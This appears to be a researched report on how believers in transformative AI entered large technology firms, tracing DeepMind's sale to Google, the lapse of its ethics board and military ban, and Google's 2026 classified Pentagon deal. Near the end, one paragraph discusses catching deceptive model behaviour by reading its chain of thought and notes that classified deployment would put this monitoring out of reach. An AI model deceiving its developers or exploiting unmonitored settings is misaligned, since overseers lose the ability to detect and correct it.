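# Whether hiring believers in transformative AI tempered or intensified the ambitions of big technology firms

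## Who were the believers, and how did they come to work for large technology firms?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2010 few people were trying to build it, and hardly any of them worked for a large company. By the end of 2026 people who expected it to arrive had founded DeepMind, which became Google's main AI laboratory, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had put money into such companies or hired their leaders. Accounts differ on whether the newcomers restrained the firms' ambitions or supplied them and set off a race that many of the newcomers said they feared.

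In this report, a believer is a person who thinks that people can build transformative AI within a working lifetime and who chooses work accordingly, out of hope, fear or both. Believers often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people, or groups of people, at nearly all of it. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. A system that did scientific research superbly might transform the economy and still be useless at most office jobs. Believers tend to combine these ideas. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a Stanford audience that AGI could have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution, ten times faster (McDowell, 2026). Firms define AGI differently, and contracts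 sometimes depend on the definition.

### Why AGI was a fringe goal

The name itself came out of a small dissenting circle. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on machines with general abilities and had the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls emailing friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had once worked for him, came up with "artificial general intelligence". The term caught on among computer scientists who disliked how narrow their field had become in the age of the chess machine Deep Blue, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

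Most of their colleagues thought the goal premature at best. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scholarly society, convened a panel of prominent researchers on AI's long-term future. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), record in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Some panelists asked for more work on defining an intelligence explosion, but the chairs also noted that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

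That disappointment was partly technical. Researchers had spent decades on methods for reasoning, planning and search that assumed the machine already had a description of its surroundings, but machines could not really see or hear. Many had given up on neural networks, the layered, brain-inspired programs that later drove the field's advance. In *Intelligence Explosion*, five years after the panel, Selman described a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers and attributed it mainly to machine perception that worked.

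Investors were no keener. Hassabis remembers British venture capitalists being "quite confused" by his two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. AGI's association with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology, did not help either. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that work on AI risk had close ties to the movement between 2000 and 2012. Scientists who spoke publicly about AGI were liable to appear at the same events as speakers on defeating ageing.

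### Believing and fearing

To think that powerful AI is near is one thing, and to be afraid of it is another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a clear case of belief with hope. Kurzweil has repeatedly forecast an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold gain in human intelligence by 2045 through merging with machines, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts. (Kurzweil put his own forecasting accuracy at 86 percent, and some independent estimates are much lower.)

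In the early 2010s, Elon Musk both believed in transformative AI and feared it. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report that Musk told Hassabis of his plan to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. At a party in July 2015, he argued to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that such machines would destroy humanity. Page, who looked forward to a digital utopia, called him a "specieist".

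Legg had already co-founded a company to build human-level machine intelligence when he discussed its dangers in a 2011 interview. He put the chance of reaching it at 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, and called AI his number one risk for the century. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

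A researcher's fear of AI, then, is a poor guide to whether they will keep building it. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he went on with the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Sebastian Mallaby recounts the exchange in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis, and *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the biography, reproduces it. A firm that hires a frightened researcher may get someone who restrains it, or a gifted researcher who works just as hard as everyone else.

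### From a lecture room to DeepMind

On 31 October 2009, Legg spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of a British transhumanist group at Birkbeck College, London. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in neuroscience at University College London and had written his doctorate on the theory of superintelligent machines. The meeting's chair, David Wood, published Legg's abstract beforehand (Wood (2009), in *Machine super intelligence*). Legg ended it by asking whether building such a machine was a good idea.

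The last of Legg's 43 slides described a bleak scenario, which Wood (2009) wrote up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (a million billion calculations a second), researchers would have powerful learning algorithms for layered neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and some would show promising results and get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. An almost human-level program moved to one of these machines might suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable results. Legg expected that no practical theory of "Friendly AI", a framework for keeping such a system safe, would exist by then.

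Wood saw two possible responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to safety, which looked very hard because they worked independently all over the world. The other was to find reasons to think AGI would come later, which struck him as reckless. Legg instead started trying to build AGI, and his 2011 interview suggests why this did not seem absurd to him. He said nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. On this reasoning, safety work has to wait, at least in part, for capability work. The argument is respectable, but it is also convenient for anybody who wants to build AGI.

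Legg's partner was Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience from University College London, where the two met. Both thought the brain could guide the design of AGI. Legg made that case at an Oxford seminar in March 2010 (Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010)), and Hassabis made it in San Francisco that August. In the San Francisco talk, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis proposed borrowing the brain's broad methods, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. He rejected both writing out every rule of thought by hand and copying the brain's wiring, which he compared to learning how Excel works by examining a computer's transistors.

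The venue was the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had founded in 2000 to create a safe self-improving AI. Futurists use "singularity" to mean the runaway change that self-improving machines would bring. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and by Hodson's account his real aim in giving the lecture was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference.

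According to *Book Review*, a Millicosm blog essay on Mallaby's biography, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel, and add that Hassabis, knowing that Thiel loved chess, had planned to use the game to approach him. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd and went to the summit because it was one of the few places where a rich man might take the plan seriously.

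Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's youth. Thiel and his venture firm put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that the company raised. Thiel's motives were nearly the reverse of Legg's. At the 2009 summit, Thiel had said he worried most about the singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Musk, the other famous early backer, was alarmed by AGI and invested around 2012 to keep an eye on it, but his money helped fund the same research.

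### Four routes into the large firms

DeepMind's founders had meant to stay independent, but the price of talent changed their minds. In the autumn of 2012 Hinton and two students published a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy, and then auctioned themselves. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, Microsoft left and came back, and Google won at $44 million while the bids were still rising. By late 2012 Thiel thought further investment in DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to the LessWrong *Book review*. Hassabis disliked fund-raising and needed computing power. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, on conditions the founders had set.

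Some believers joined large firms when those firms bought their companies, which gave the buyer both the people and the technology. When a firm invests in a laboratory instead, the laboratory stays outside the firm and influences it through contracts and shared products. Direct hiring brings individuals into the firm's chain of command without their company. Believers also leave large firms to found competing laboratories, which can change those firms from outside. In the table, the deals up to 2023 come from Metz and colleagues, the moves of 2026 from Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), and the hires of 2024 and 2025 from the companies' own announcements.

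| Date | Event | Route |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for $650 million (Hodson gives $600 million) | Acquisition |
| Late 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers found OpenAI | Founding a rival |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | Investment |
| 2021 | About 15 people, led by Dario Amodei, start Anthropic after leaving OpenAI | Founding a rival |
| 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2 billion | Investment |
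| March 2024 | Microsoft hires Suleyman, by then head of the start-up Inflection AI | Direct hiring |
| June 2024 | Amazon hires David Luan, head of the start-up Adept | Direct hiring |
| June 2025 | Meta buys a large stake in Scale AI and hires its chief executive, Alexandr Wang | Investment and direct hiring |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI hires Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead work on self-improving AI | Direct hiring |
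| August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, leaves to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate AI research | Founding a rival |

The sorting is rougher than the table suggests. Google is backing Discovery Loop and supplying it with computing power, so Dean's departure is partly an investment by Google. Suleyman's status as a believer is doubtful. The Millicosm *Book Review* says outright that he never was one, and contrasts his interest in better hospital pagers with Legg's talk of radical life extension. He counts here because the definition is based on choices of work as well as private conviction, and co-founding a company to build AGI was an unusual choice in 2010.

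### Effects and how to measure them

A believer's arrival, or departure, could affect a firm in four ways:

- *Tempering*: the firm builds, releases or sells less, later or under tighter limits than it otherwise would have.
- *Redirecting*: the firm changes what it aims at, for example from products to AGI, without necessarily changing its speed.
- *Intensifying*: the firm or its rivals spend more, move faster or aim higher than they otherwise would have.
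- *None*: the firm does roughly what it would have done anyway.

The evidence covers a firm's stated goal, its spending on AI, how quickly it releases systems, and the limits it puts on their use. Stated goals are the weakest evidence, since a chief executive can easily adopt the word "superintelligence". Spending is harder to fake but has many causes. The measures can also move in opposite directions at one firm. DeepMind's founders asked Google to keep their technology out of military use, which was a tempering influence, but the same deal gave them the money to pursue AGI on a much larger scale.

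Judging any of these effects means comparing what a firm did with what it would have done without the believers, which nobody observed. This is true even of redirecting, since a firm may change its aims unprompted. Firms also did not take on believers at random. According to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company, so Google's later ambition may have come more from him than from the believers it took on. Neural networks began to work in the same years the believers arrived, which gave firms reason to spend more with or without them. One firm's purchase can also change what happens elsewhere, as when Musk's anger at losing DeepMind to Google helped to produce OpenAI. Much of the testimony comes from people with reputations at stake. Hassabis spoke with Mallaby for over thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' notice of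 *The Infinity Machine* (2026), while most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously. Facebook, which bid for DeepMind and lost, is an imperfect comparison because it already differed from Google before the purchase. Hassabis turned down its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, partly because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

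## Did the conditions DeepMind set when Google bought it hold?

Metz and colleagues report that, besides money, DeepMind's founders wanted Google to promise that it would not use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI the company built. Neither condition works today as the founders intended. The oversight board met once, in 2015. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, which the Pentagon has been able to use on classified networks since April 2026, reportedly for any lawful government purpose.

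### What the founders asked for and why Google agreed

Hassabis did not have to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash, Hodson reports, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for its research by designing games. Hassabis has said in interviews that Page argued against staying independent by telling him he could either spend his career building a company on Google's scale to fund the work on AGI, or use the one Page had already built. This was a strong argument to Hassabis, who disliked raising money. It did not settle who would control the AGI, and the founders negotiated with Google for much of 2013.

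Facebook offered DeepMind's founders a bigger payout than Google did, according to Metz and colleagues, but Zuckerberg would not agree to the conditions. Hassabis already doubted how much Zuckerberg cared about AI, so the conditions were probably not the only reason the founders turned Facebook down. Still, they accepted less money and got the conditions, which is better evidence that they cared about the conditions than anything they said.

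Early reports disagreed on the price Google paid for DeepMind. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, repeated a figure of $400 million from the technology news site Re/code. On the same day Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put it at more than $500 million, and later accounts give $600 million or $650 million. Efrati also reported, from two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to an ethics board. The public knew from the first day that there would be a board, but not who would sit on it or what it could do.

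Hodson reported in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, so Google could not simply take it. This account rests largely on one person familiar with the transaction. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

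Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, yet signed away control of what could become the laboratory's most valuable product. The most likely explanation is that the product did not exist. Even Legg thought it as likely as not that human-level AI was more than a decade away. But refusing the condition might have meant losing people Google wanted immediately. Re/code's sources described the purchase as largely an acquisition of talent and said that Page had led the deal himself.

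Google also gave up little by agreeing to the military ban, because it had little defence business at the time. When it bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in December 2013, its executives told The New York Times that they did not plan to turn Google into a military contractor. Both promises would become hard to keep only if DeepMind's work became valuable, which is also when the founders would need them most.

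### The board that met once

The ethics board met only once, on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Musk, who was a member. According to Metz and colleagues, Suleyman warned in a presentation that AI would spread disinformation and take so many jobs that the public would turn on Google, and that Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed, but Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, thought the worries were overblown, and Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

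Little of this resembles oversight. The board had no AGI to rule on, and by this account it spent its time on a general argument about the economy. It was also not independent in any ordinary sense, since Google's own leaders attended. Its host helped found OpenAI, a direct rival, four months later. According to one of Hodson's sources, all three DeepMind founders, whose work the board was meant to check, also had seats.

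In 2019 Hodson's source still described the agreement as solid legal backing for DeepMind, while Metz and colleagues say the board had been dormant since 2015. Both accounts can be true if the contract stayed in force but nobody used it. A board with authority over AGI has nothing to do until AGI arrives, but somebody must decide when that has happened. A board that never meets is badly placed to notice, and Google would have had every reason to say that AGI had not yet arrived.

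### Project Mario

Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet. Page would run Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai would run Google. Alphabet would hold several separate businesses, so DeepMind could in principle become one of them, with its own board. DeepMind's founders spent 2016 to 2018 trying to make that happen. Mallaby's biography recounts the effort, which was code-named Project Mario.

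The proposal was for a nine-member board, with three members chosen by DeepMind, three by Alphabet, and three independent. Neither side would have a majority, so the independent members would decide any disagreement. This would have been a large concession by Alphabet, which would still own and fund DeepMind but could be outvoted on its board. The founders wanted more than they had obtained in 2014, because a company board decides budgets and products every year, whether or not AGI has arrived.

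The founders also prepared to leave. They planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. Google owned DeepMind's shares, and the founders could not simply take its code, so the threat was mainly that the researchers would go with them. The threat was credible because, as Hodson found, many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. According to Metz and colleagues, Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

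At one stage the founders had a term sheet that would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was roughly four times the £282 million that DeepMind lost in 2017. But a term sheet, which parties sign before a full contract, is usually not binding. The agreement collapsed in 2018, and the founders had no enforceable right to the money. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who later resigned from Google DeepMind, says that Pichai refused.

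The founders found it hard to get a power after the sale that they had not secured before it. In 2013 they had a rival bidder, but by 2017 they could only threaten to resign. If they resigned, they would lose their computers and much of their past work, and Google could weaken the threat by paying people more. DeepMind had also become financially dependent on its owner. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and spent £200 million on staff alone.

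There was a smaller example in November 2018. Suleyman had led DeepMind Health, which sold hospitals an app called Streams that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. He had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Google announced its own health division on 8 November, and news broke five days later that DeepMind Health would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said that no contracts had moved yet and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

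The health unit also had an outside watchdog, an Independent Review Panel. One member, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed at a request for the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind's spokesperson had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, disagreed with Bracken, saying that its members' freedom to speak in public made it quite radical. Both descriptions may be fair, since the panel could criticise DeepMind openly but had no vote on whether Google absorbed the unit.

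The wider talks continued until 2021. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, reasoning that no single corporate entity should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. An ethics board would still review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would fill most of the seats.

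In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in response to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Hassabis ran the combined unit, which has since built Google's main commercial models. Any formal rights that survived from the Review Agreement now covered technology that was hard to tell apart from Google's own.

### From a ban on weapons to "any lawful government purpose"

For some years the military condition looked more secure than the oversight board, partly because Google adopted a similar rule for itself. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles. Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that they listed applications Google would not pursue. These included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted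 norms. Turner credits the principles with Google's decision that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

Also in 2018, DeepMind, all its co-founders and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, signed a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons.

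The three commitments differed in scope. The 2014 condition covered only DeepMind's technology, and the rest of Google went on selling cloud computing and AI tools to governments. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes one such deal, Project Nimbus, which supplies Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with AI tools. The 2018 principles covered all of Google, but Google had written them and could change them. The pledge's only means of enforcement was its signers' willingness to resign.

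Google rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025, removing the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-signed the post announcing the change. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the update cited global competition in AI and called on governments and companies to cooperate on AI for national security. The principles still called for human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights. Turner says the working test became whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Google would now judge this case by case instead of ruling out certain uses in advance.

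Contracts followed within months. In July 2025 Google announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's digital and AI office (Kelly, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, 2025). The official notice, which the contracts database HigherGov reproduces, described prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains". In December the Pentagon chose Gemini for a new AI platform for its roughly three million civilian and military employees (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees*, 2025).

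Some limits were still in place after these deals. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used a lawsuit to obtain more than 400 heavily redacted pages on the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. All four companies agreed to build tools to improve "military advantage" or help with military decisions. The documents include OpenAI's later contract for classified networks, but Biddle was still waiting for Google's in September 2026.

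Google signed that one on Monday 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) had confirmation from a Pentagon official, and Google said that it had amended its existing contract. The fullest account of the terms came from The Information, and Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), a Reuters story, relays it. Four provisions matter:

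- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose.
- Both sides declare that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are not intended uses, and that the system "should not be used for" them unless people exercise appropriate oversight and control.
- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

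Turner reads "should not" in the sentence about weapons as non-binding, and the rest of the contract supports that reading, though EconoTimes reports that the BBC described the sentence as a limit. The sentence permits surveillance and autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight, a word the reported terms don't define. Google could not veto a use if it thought the oversight inadequate, and it probably would not find out about the use, because the work is classified.

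In its statement in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google defended the arrangement as responsible, mentioned logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, and repeated that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms and that only Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

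The contract is still secret, so this account depends on leaks and company statements. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2 July 2026) that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts' breadth or substance except that they allow classified use. Google may have obtained a stronger limit that has not leaked, but it has had good reason to publicise one, and it has pointed only to a consensus and to its own policies.

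### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner's essay is the most detailed account of what happened to the military commitments inside Google. Turner began campaigning in January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead. The campaign first aimed to make Google stop selling cloud services to the department's agencies. Within weeks, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner concluded that Google would face the same demand and give in.

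He judged that petitions and mass resignations would not sway Pichai, but that one irreplaceable person might. He chose Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to fight for them, and several senior colleagues signalled that they would back Dean in a confrontation with Pichai. In March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, breaking publicly with Google's silence.

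The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract eight years earlier, in 2018, after staff protests. The researchers' signatures added to their concern that Google might back out again. These doubts delayed a deal at most, and only briefly.

Turner also drafted a replacement for what DeepMind had lost. The 25-page proposal contained contract language ruling out uses such as targeting without human control, while allowing others such as missile defence. It also called for a seven-member review body, appointed by Google's chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud, the division that sells to the Pentagon. The body could delay a contract for up to ten days, but it could only advise. If management overrode it, a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would record the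 fact. This was a very modest request compared with the nine-member board of 2016, and it was meant to make it embarrassing for management to ignore the advice.

When Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the idea of heading the body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They passed Turner to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed before they gave one. Turner says senior managers had insisted throughout March that Google would never accept such terms. In the final weekend more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Turner learned of the signing from a group chat at 11.45 at night.

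He stopped working, resigned, and went public in mid-July, the date that OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) gives for the case. Two more people resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military uses. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, left because she did not want to help a company that would help kill people. Her objection was to present-day war and did not stem from fears about AGI.

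Turner is a party to the dispute and says so. Some of the story has outside support, including the petition, which The New York Times reported, but other parts are inference. Turner thinks Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so valuable would have produced a binding clause in the contract. That is plausible but unproven. Turner has kept the lunch conversation private. Dean left Google in August, after the essay appeared. Turner has since added a note praising the departure as consistent with the pledge, while conceding that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon.

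But the essay also notes that Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, so the review can block projects. Turner replies that such a review can work only when Google knows what a customer wants to do. When Google sells a general-purpose model for any lawful use, there is no particular use to examine.

Turner's last argument concerns the other 2014 condition, the oversight of AGI. Developers can catch some deceptive behaviour in a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A classified network does not send data back to Google, so Google's safety staff could not read that reasoning, and Turner doubts the military would have people trained to do it. He is guessing about the technical set-up, though Google had said in 2025 that customers could run Gemini on isolated systems at the Top Secret level. If he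 is right, the Pentagon could use a future Gemini that came close to AGI on a network where no DeepMind board, however independent, could check on it.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis has concluded from all this that mutual trust and taking part in the company's decisions work better than an oversight board. In the remarks Turner quotes, he predicts that such a board would fail to act well "when it came to the crunch".

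The 2014 agreement gave DeepMind strong rights on paper, but the ethics board met only once. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a clear legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, but when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it had to take him back within days. DeepMind's informal influence did protect it for a while. Hodson found in 2019, five years after the sale, that Google had not interfered much with its research, and attributed this to the staff's loyalty to Hassabis, good publicity and Page's sympathy, none of which was in a contract.

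However, informal influence can end without any formal decision. Page gave up his executive role in December 2019, and Pichai, who had never made the founders any promise, took over Alphabet as well as Google. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google presented this as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab, which would have no new chief executive, was becoming less separate.

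His argument is also awkward because Hassabis came to prefer trust after Google had refused him the independent board he spent years seeking. DeepMind's history doesn't show that such boards fail, because the nine-member board was never tried. The failures were a dormant panel with Google's leaders present, and then a set of negotiations. The April 2026 contract was a fairly direct test of the alternative. Hassabis had the seat, had signed the pledge, and had co-signed the change that removed Google's ban. The reported terms contain no binding limit on weapons. His presence may have averted something worse, as Turner allows, but the terms could not have been much weaker.

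The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* notes that something like this is now happening even though Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that it would not, and calls this "a cautionary tale". Turner describes DeepMind as an experiment in governance that failed. The critics' simpler reading fits the order of events well. Each safeguard failed once it began to conflict with Google's interests, and the people who had asked for it could not enforce it.

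It is less clear what an independent DeepMind would have done. OpenAI and Anthropic were both independent laboratories whose founders worried about AI, and in July 2025 both signed the same kind of Pentagon contract as Google. When the Pentagon demanded broader rights in 2026, OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused. An independent DeepMind could have refused too, but Hassabis might have agreed anyway, since he now argues that Google must work with governments so that democratic values win out.

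The military ban failed. The founders wanted DeepMind's technology kept out of military hands, and the Pentagon now has it. It is less clear that the promise about AGI has failed too, as the critics assume, because nobody claims to have triggered it. It may be dead, or it may survive as a clause in a contract that Google has never cancelled. In the meantime it has almost no value, because Google would have to admit that AGI had arrived and would lose control of it as a result.

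The conditions may have had their largest practical effect in 2014, before anyone had tested them, by bringing DeepMind into Google. The founders cared about the conditions enough to turn down more money from Facebook, which had refused them. If Google had refused too, DeepMind might have stayed independent for longer or sold to another buyer. By agreeing, Google got the researchers and the technology at once.

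## Did DeepMind make Google more ambitious about AI?

Google's founders wanted artificial intelligence long before DeepMind existed. In an October 2000 interview, which Fortune (2025) quotes, Larry Page said AI would be "the ultimate version of Google", because an ideal search engine would have to understand everything on the web. In May 2002 he told a Stanford audience that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to a book chapter on O'Reilly's site. Computer scientists use the term for problems that only a machine with general intelligence could solve. So DeepMind cannot have given Page the idea, though it may have led Google to act on it sooner, spend more on it or build different things.

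### Google's AI work before the purchase

Google's main AI effort before 2014 was Google Brain. Early in 2011 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor working with Google, told Jeff Dean about Project Marvin, an internal experiment with neural networks. Dean began working on it in his "20 percent time", which Google let engineers spend on their own ideas. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain* adds that Dean soon brought in a colleague, Greg Corrado, and that Ng invited Quoc Le, one of his graduate students. The group built DistBelief, software that spread the training of one large network over many computers in Google's data centres. According to History of Information, Brain began in Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects, and did so well that Google moved it into the main company.

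Google had also started hiring believers. Kurzweil joined in December 2012, and Hinton in March 2013 after the auction for his company. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, dates the first work on its Tensor Processing Units, chips designed for neural networks, to 2014 (Fortune, 2025). The motive was an ordinary product, voice search. Google's engineers had calculated that if people used it for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising their speech, the company would have to double its data centres.

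Without DeepMind, Google would still have had neural networks, good people to improve them and chips to run them on. Brain's researchers pursued general questions and published freely, but they worked close to products such as speech recognition and, later, translation. They were not assigned to build AGI, which was Hassabis's whole purpose. He sold DeepMind because he thought Google's computers would help him build it sooner. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he recalls telling Page that DeepMind might turn out to be the most important acquisition Google had ever made.

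### What Google paid to keep DeepMind going

DeepMind is a British company that has to file accounts, so outsiders can see roughly what it cost. The 2019 and 2020 figures below come from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, and the 2024 figures come from Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. The last column is the revenue plus the loss, or minus the profit.

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss | Approximate costs |
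|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £282 million loss | £340 million |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | $649 million loss (about £480 million) | £740 million |
| 2020 | £826.2 million | £43.8 million profit | £780 million |
| 2024 | £1.33 billion | £217 million operating profit | £1.1 billion |

DeepMind's costs are a better measure of Google's commitment than its profit, because DeepMind sells its services to other Alphabet companies and Alphabet largely decides whether it makes a profit. Those costs more than tripled between 2017 and 2024. Between 2019 and 2020 they rose only slightly while revenue tripled. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the increase in revenue, and ITPro mentions a suspicion of creative accounting. Before the profits began, Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses with loans, and it wrote off £1.1 billion of them in 2019.

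Most of the money went on staff, who cost £473 million in 2019, a large sum for a laboratory with no products to sell. Many of the researchers earned £1 million a year or more. But DeepMind's loss that year was less than 2 percent of Alphabet's profit, so Google could afford to be patient. By 2024 Alphabet was spending about $1.4 billion a year on DeepMind, close to the $1.5 billion a year in the term sheet that DeepMind's founders had failed to turn into a contract, and it had kept control of the laboratory.

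Hassabis also tried to make money without Google. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) describes a hedge fund that Hassabis secretly built inside DeepMind to compete with Jim Simons, the mathematician who grew rich by trading with computer models. A successful fund would have given the founders something to bargain with, but Alphabet continued to fund DeepMind.

### Games, Go and proteins

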